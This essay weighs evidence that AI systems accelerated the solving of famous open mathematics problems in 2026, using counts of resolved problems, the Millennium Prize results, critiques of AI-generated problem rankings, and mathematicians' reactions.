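A company's choice of which successes to announce doesn't affect which problems mathematicians have been discussing for decades. In early December, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in six months, a period when AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, produced many solutions. That is more than the total from 1992 through 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any year.

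An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, provides a rough check on this baseline. It collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that their half-life was about 100 years, meaning that about half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about 21 of 100 open conjectures would be resolved in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's total of fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025. The expected number in six months is 0.35, so 32 is about 90 times as many as expected. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its data, but a bias would have to be enormous to account for this difference.

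The count of 32 also has weaknesses. Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets rather than how difficult it is, and problems with distinctive names are easier to search for. A famous solution also leads to many new papers that mention the problem, so a ranking that includes those papers will favour problems that AI has solved. One breakthrough may solve several related problems and be counted several times. Some of the solutions are so recent that someone may still find an error in them.

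These weaknesses probably don't explain most of the increase. Even if half of the 32 turned out to be wrong, partial or duplicates, the remaining 16 in six months would still be eight times the pace of the best earlier year.

METR's August note covers several older lists and predates the largest results. METR used AI agents to collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain.

| List | Resolved without AI by August 2026 | Resolved with AI by August 2026 |
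|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems of 1900, split into 28 parts | 12 | 0 |
| Smale's 18 problems of 1998 | 4 | 1 (Jacobian conjecture) |
| The seven Millennium Prize Problems of 2000 | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project, 78 problems in computational geometry | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems, circulated since 2018 | 14 | 2 (one of them only half resolved) |

METR called these three AI resolutions weak evidence that mathematics was speeding up, and a simple calculation supports that judgement. From 2019 to 2025, people resolved slightly fewer than two of Green's problems a year. In roughly the first eight months after his December 2025 revision, three were resolved, two of them with AI. If the old rate had continued, the chance of three or more resolutions in that time would have been about 12 per cent.

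METR also found a rise in solutions to Erdős problems, but it could not explain why the rise began in 2024, and the dates were unreliable. The number of papers is an even worse measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but that increase is little help in estimating how many contained a real discovery.

The evidence became much stronger in the autumn, when the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs settled two of the seven Millennium problems within eleven weeks. People had settled one in the previous 26 years. If one such problem were solved every 26 years on average, the chance of two being solved within eleven weeks of each other at any point in a 26-year period would be below 1 per cent. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, long before large language models existed, so nobody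 could have put those two on the list to make AI look good.

The claim that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems is weaker evidence because AI models ranked the problems by importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of problems and combines the results into a ranking, which the site describes as "not an expert consensus". OpenAI's models have as much weight as any others. If the features that lead models to rate a problem as important, such as a large literature, also make it easy for models to solve, the ranking will favour AI.

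The ranking is also weak evidence of which problems were still open. The edition is dated 6 October 2026, the day of OpenAI's release, and has separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries. It labels only six as having a solution under review, far fewer than 90, so its labels may lag behind the results or use a stricter standard. The list can still help readers learn what a problem is about. But Bloom's top ten, Green's list and the Millennium problems are better tests of AI, because experts chose them before any AI system had solved them.

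### Selective evidence on the sceptical side

Sceptics can select evidence too, most simply by quoting an old failure as if it described current models. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That fairly corrected exaggerated readings of Claude's partial result, but quoting it in December would be misleading. METR's note found "no sign of acceleration" in the record for matrix multiplication and said that people had made every improvement so far, but OpenAI's faster method appeared about two months later.

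Failures by the same company's earlier models go out of date just as quickly. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned that the model behind the August results had tried the Millennium problems without success. A newer model solved one of them in early September. A report of a failure should therefore include the date and the model's name, and by late 2026 even a failure from a few months earlier was weak evidence of what the best systems could not do.

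Caution about a new result should also end once somebody has checked it. The summary of Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still refers to an Anthropic employee's "claim" to have solved the problem, two weeks after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

Some people also decide that a problem was easy or unimportant after AI has solved it. Xiaolei Wu, whose reaction to the October release appears in Proofs and Prompts, found nearly all the major open problems of his field, group theory, on OpenAI's list. That day he also saw people claim that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, a stage he guessed he "had already passed."

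Sometimes this kind of reassessment is right. Several of the early Erdős solutions were short deductions from known theorems, and nobody had worked seriously on the problems. A fair way to check is to read what specialists wrote about a problem before AI solved it. It is also reasonable to ask critics who call a solved problem unimportant which unsolved problems would count as important, and to record their answer before the next model comes out.

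Wu's reaction also shows that tests of a public model, though good evidence about that model, can mislead about the best AI systems. He had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a much-studied group, is amenable, and it had always failed. When OpenAI's internal model proved that F is not amenable, he supposed that he had lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they easily passed that.

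Other forecasts were far too high. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that by the end of 2026 at least a million conjectures and open problems would be settled, and that 99 per cent of the questions then current would be completely solved. Resolving 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months is unprecedented, but it is far short of 99 per cent. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, published on thezvi, recalls that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics. That history is a good reason to distrust confident claims that models will never be able to do something, but it isn't evidence of their current abilities.

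### How mathematicians read the results

Many mathematicians accepted the October results as a major change within days. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis (RH) was "complete science fiction". Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari as calling it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

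Henry Wilton, a group theorist, cared about at least a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list and was angry about the release. He expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months, and from a quick look, the quality of the writing seemed to vary wildly. He also complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed, which he considered necessary for any serious scientific discussion. The total of about 4,000 problems partly addresses this complaint, but how OpenAI selected them is still unclear.

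Others accept that AI can prove theorems but dispute whether this is good for mathematics. In September the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected to an event at Caltech where participants would use language models to work on open problems, with $2 million of credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter accuses AI companies of using mathematics as advertising and of leaving mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or recognition. The complaint is mainly about the companies' behavior, and it can be justified even if every proof is correct.

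The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could do new things with them, some of practical value. He also wants the community to press AI companies to behave better.

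Philosophical objections to the Riemann proof concern what a proof is for. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, millions of lines of code that nobody understands are not a proof. Mathematical practice gives the definition some support, since mathematicians often value a proof more for its ideas than for its conclusion. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

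But the objection doesn't undermine most of the evidence about AI's ability. A system that has established the truth of the Riemann hypothesis has done something people could not do, whatever we call the result, and mathematicians can now rely on every theorem that assumed it. De Toffoli and Duede's standard might also exclude the classification of finite simple groups, which no single person has fully understood, although different specialists understood its parts. Some of the AI results meet the standard at least in part. Number theorists had worked through the October proof about the zeta function within two weeks, and Shpilka's exposition gives people a way to learn the new method for matrices.

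In his lecture *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao proposed that mathematicians give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it. He especially values finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Nicholas Williams considers human understanding the goal of mathematics but is sad that solving problems will no longer set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford worries more about students, who may see little reason to spend years learning to do what a model can do in hours.

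In September Tao also warned that mathematicians may run short of good problems. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a digit of pi too far along to compute, but most such problems are too easy, impossible or unlikely to lead to anything. A shortage of good problems would also make AI harder to test. The best evidence comes from problems that experts singled out long before the models existed, and each one solved leaves fewer for testing the next model.
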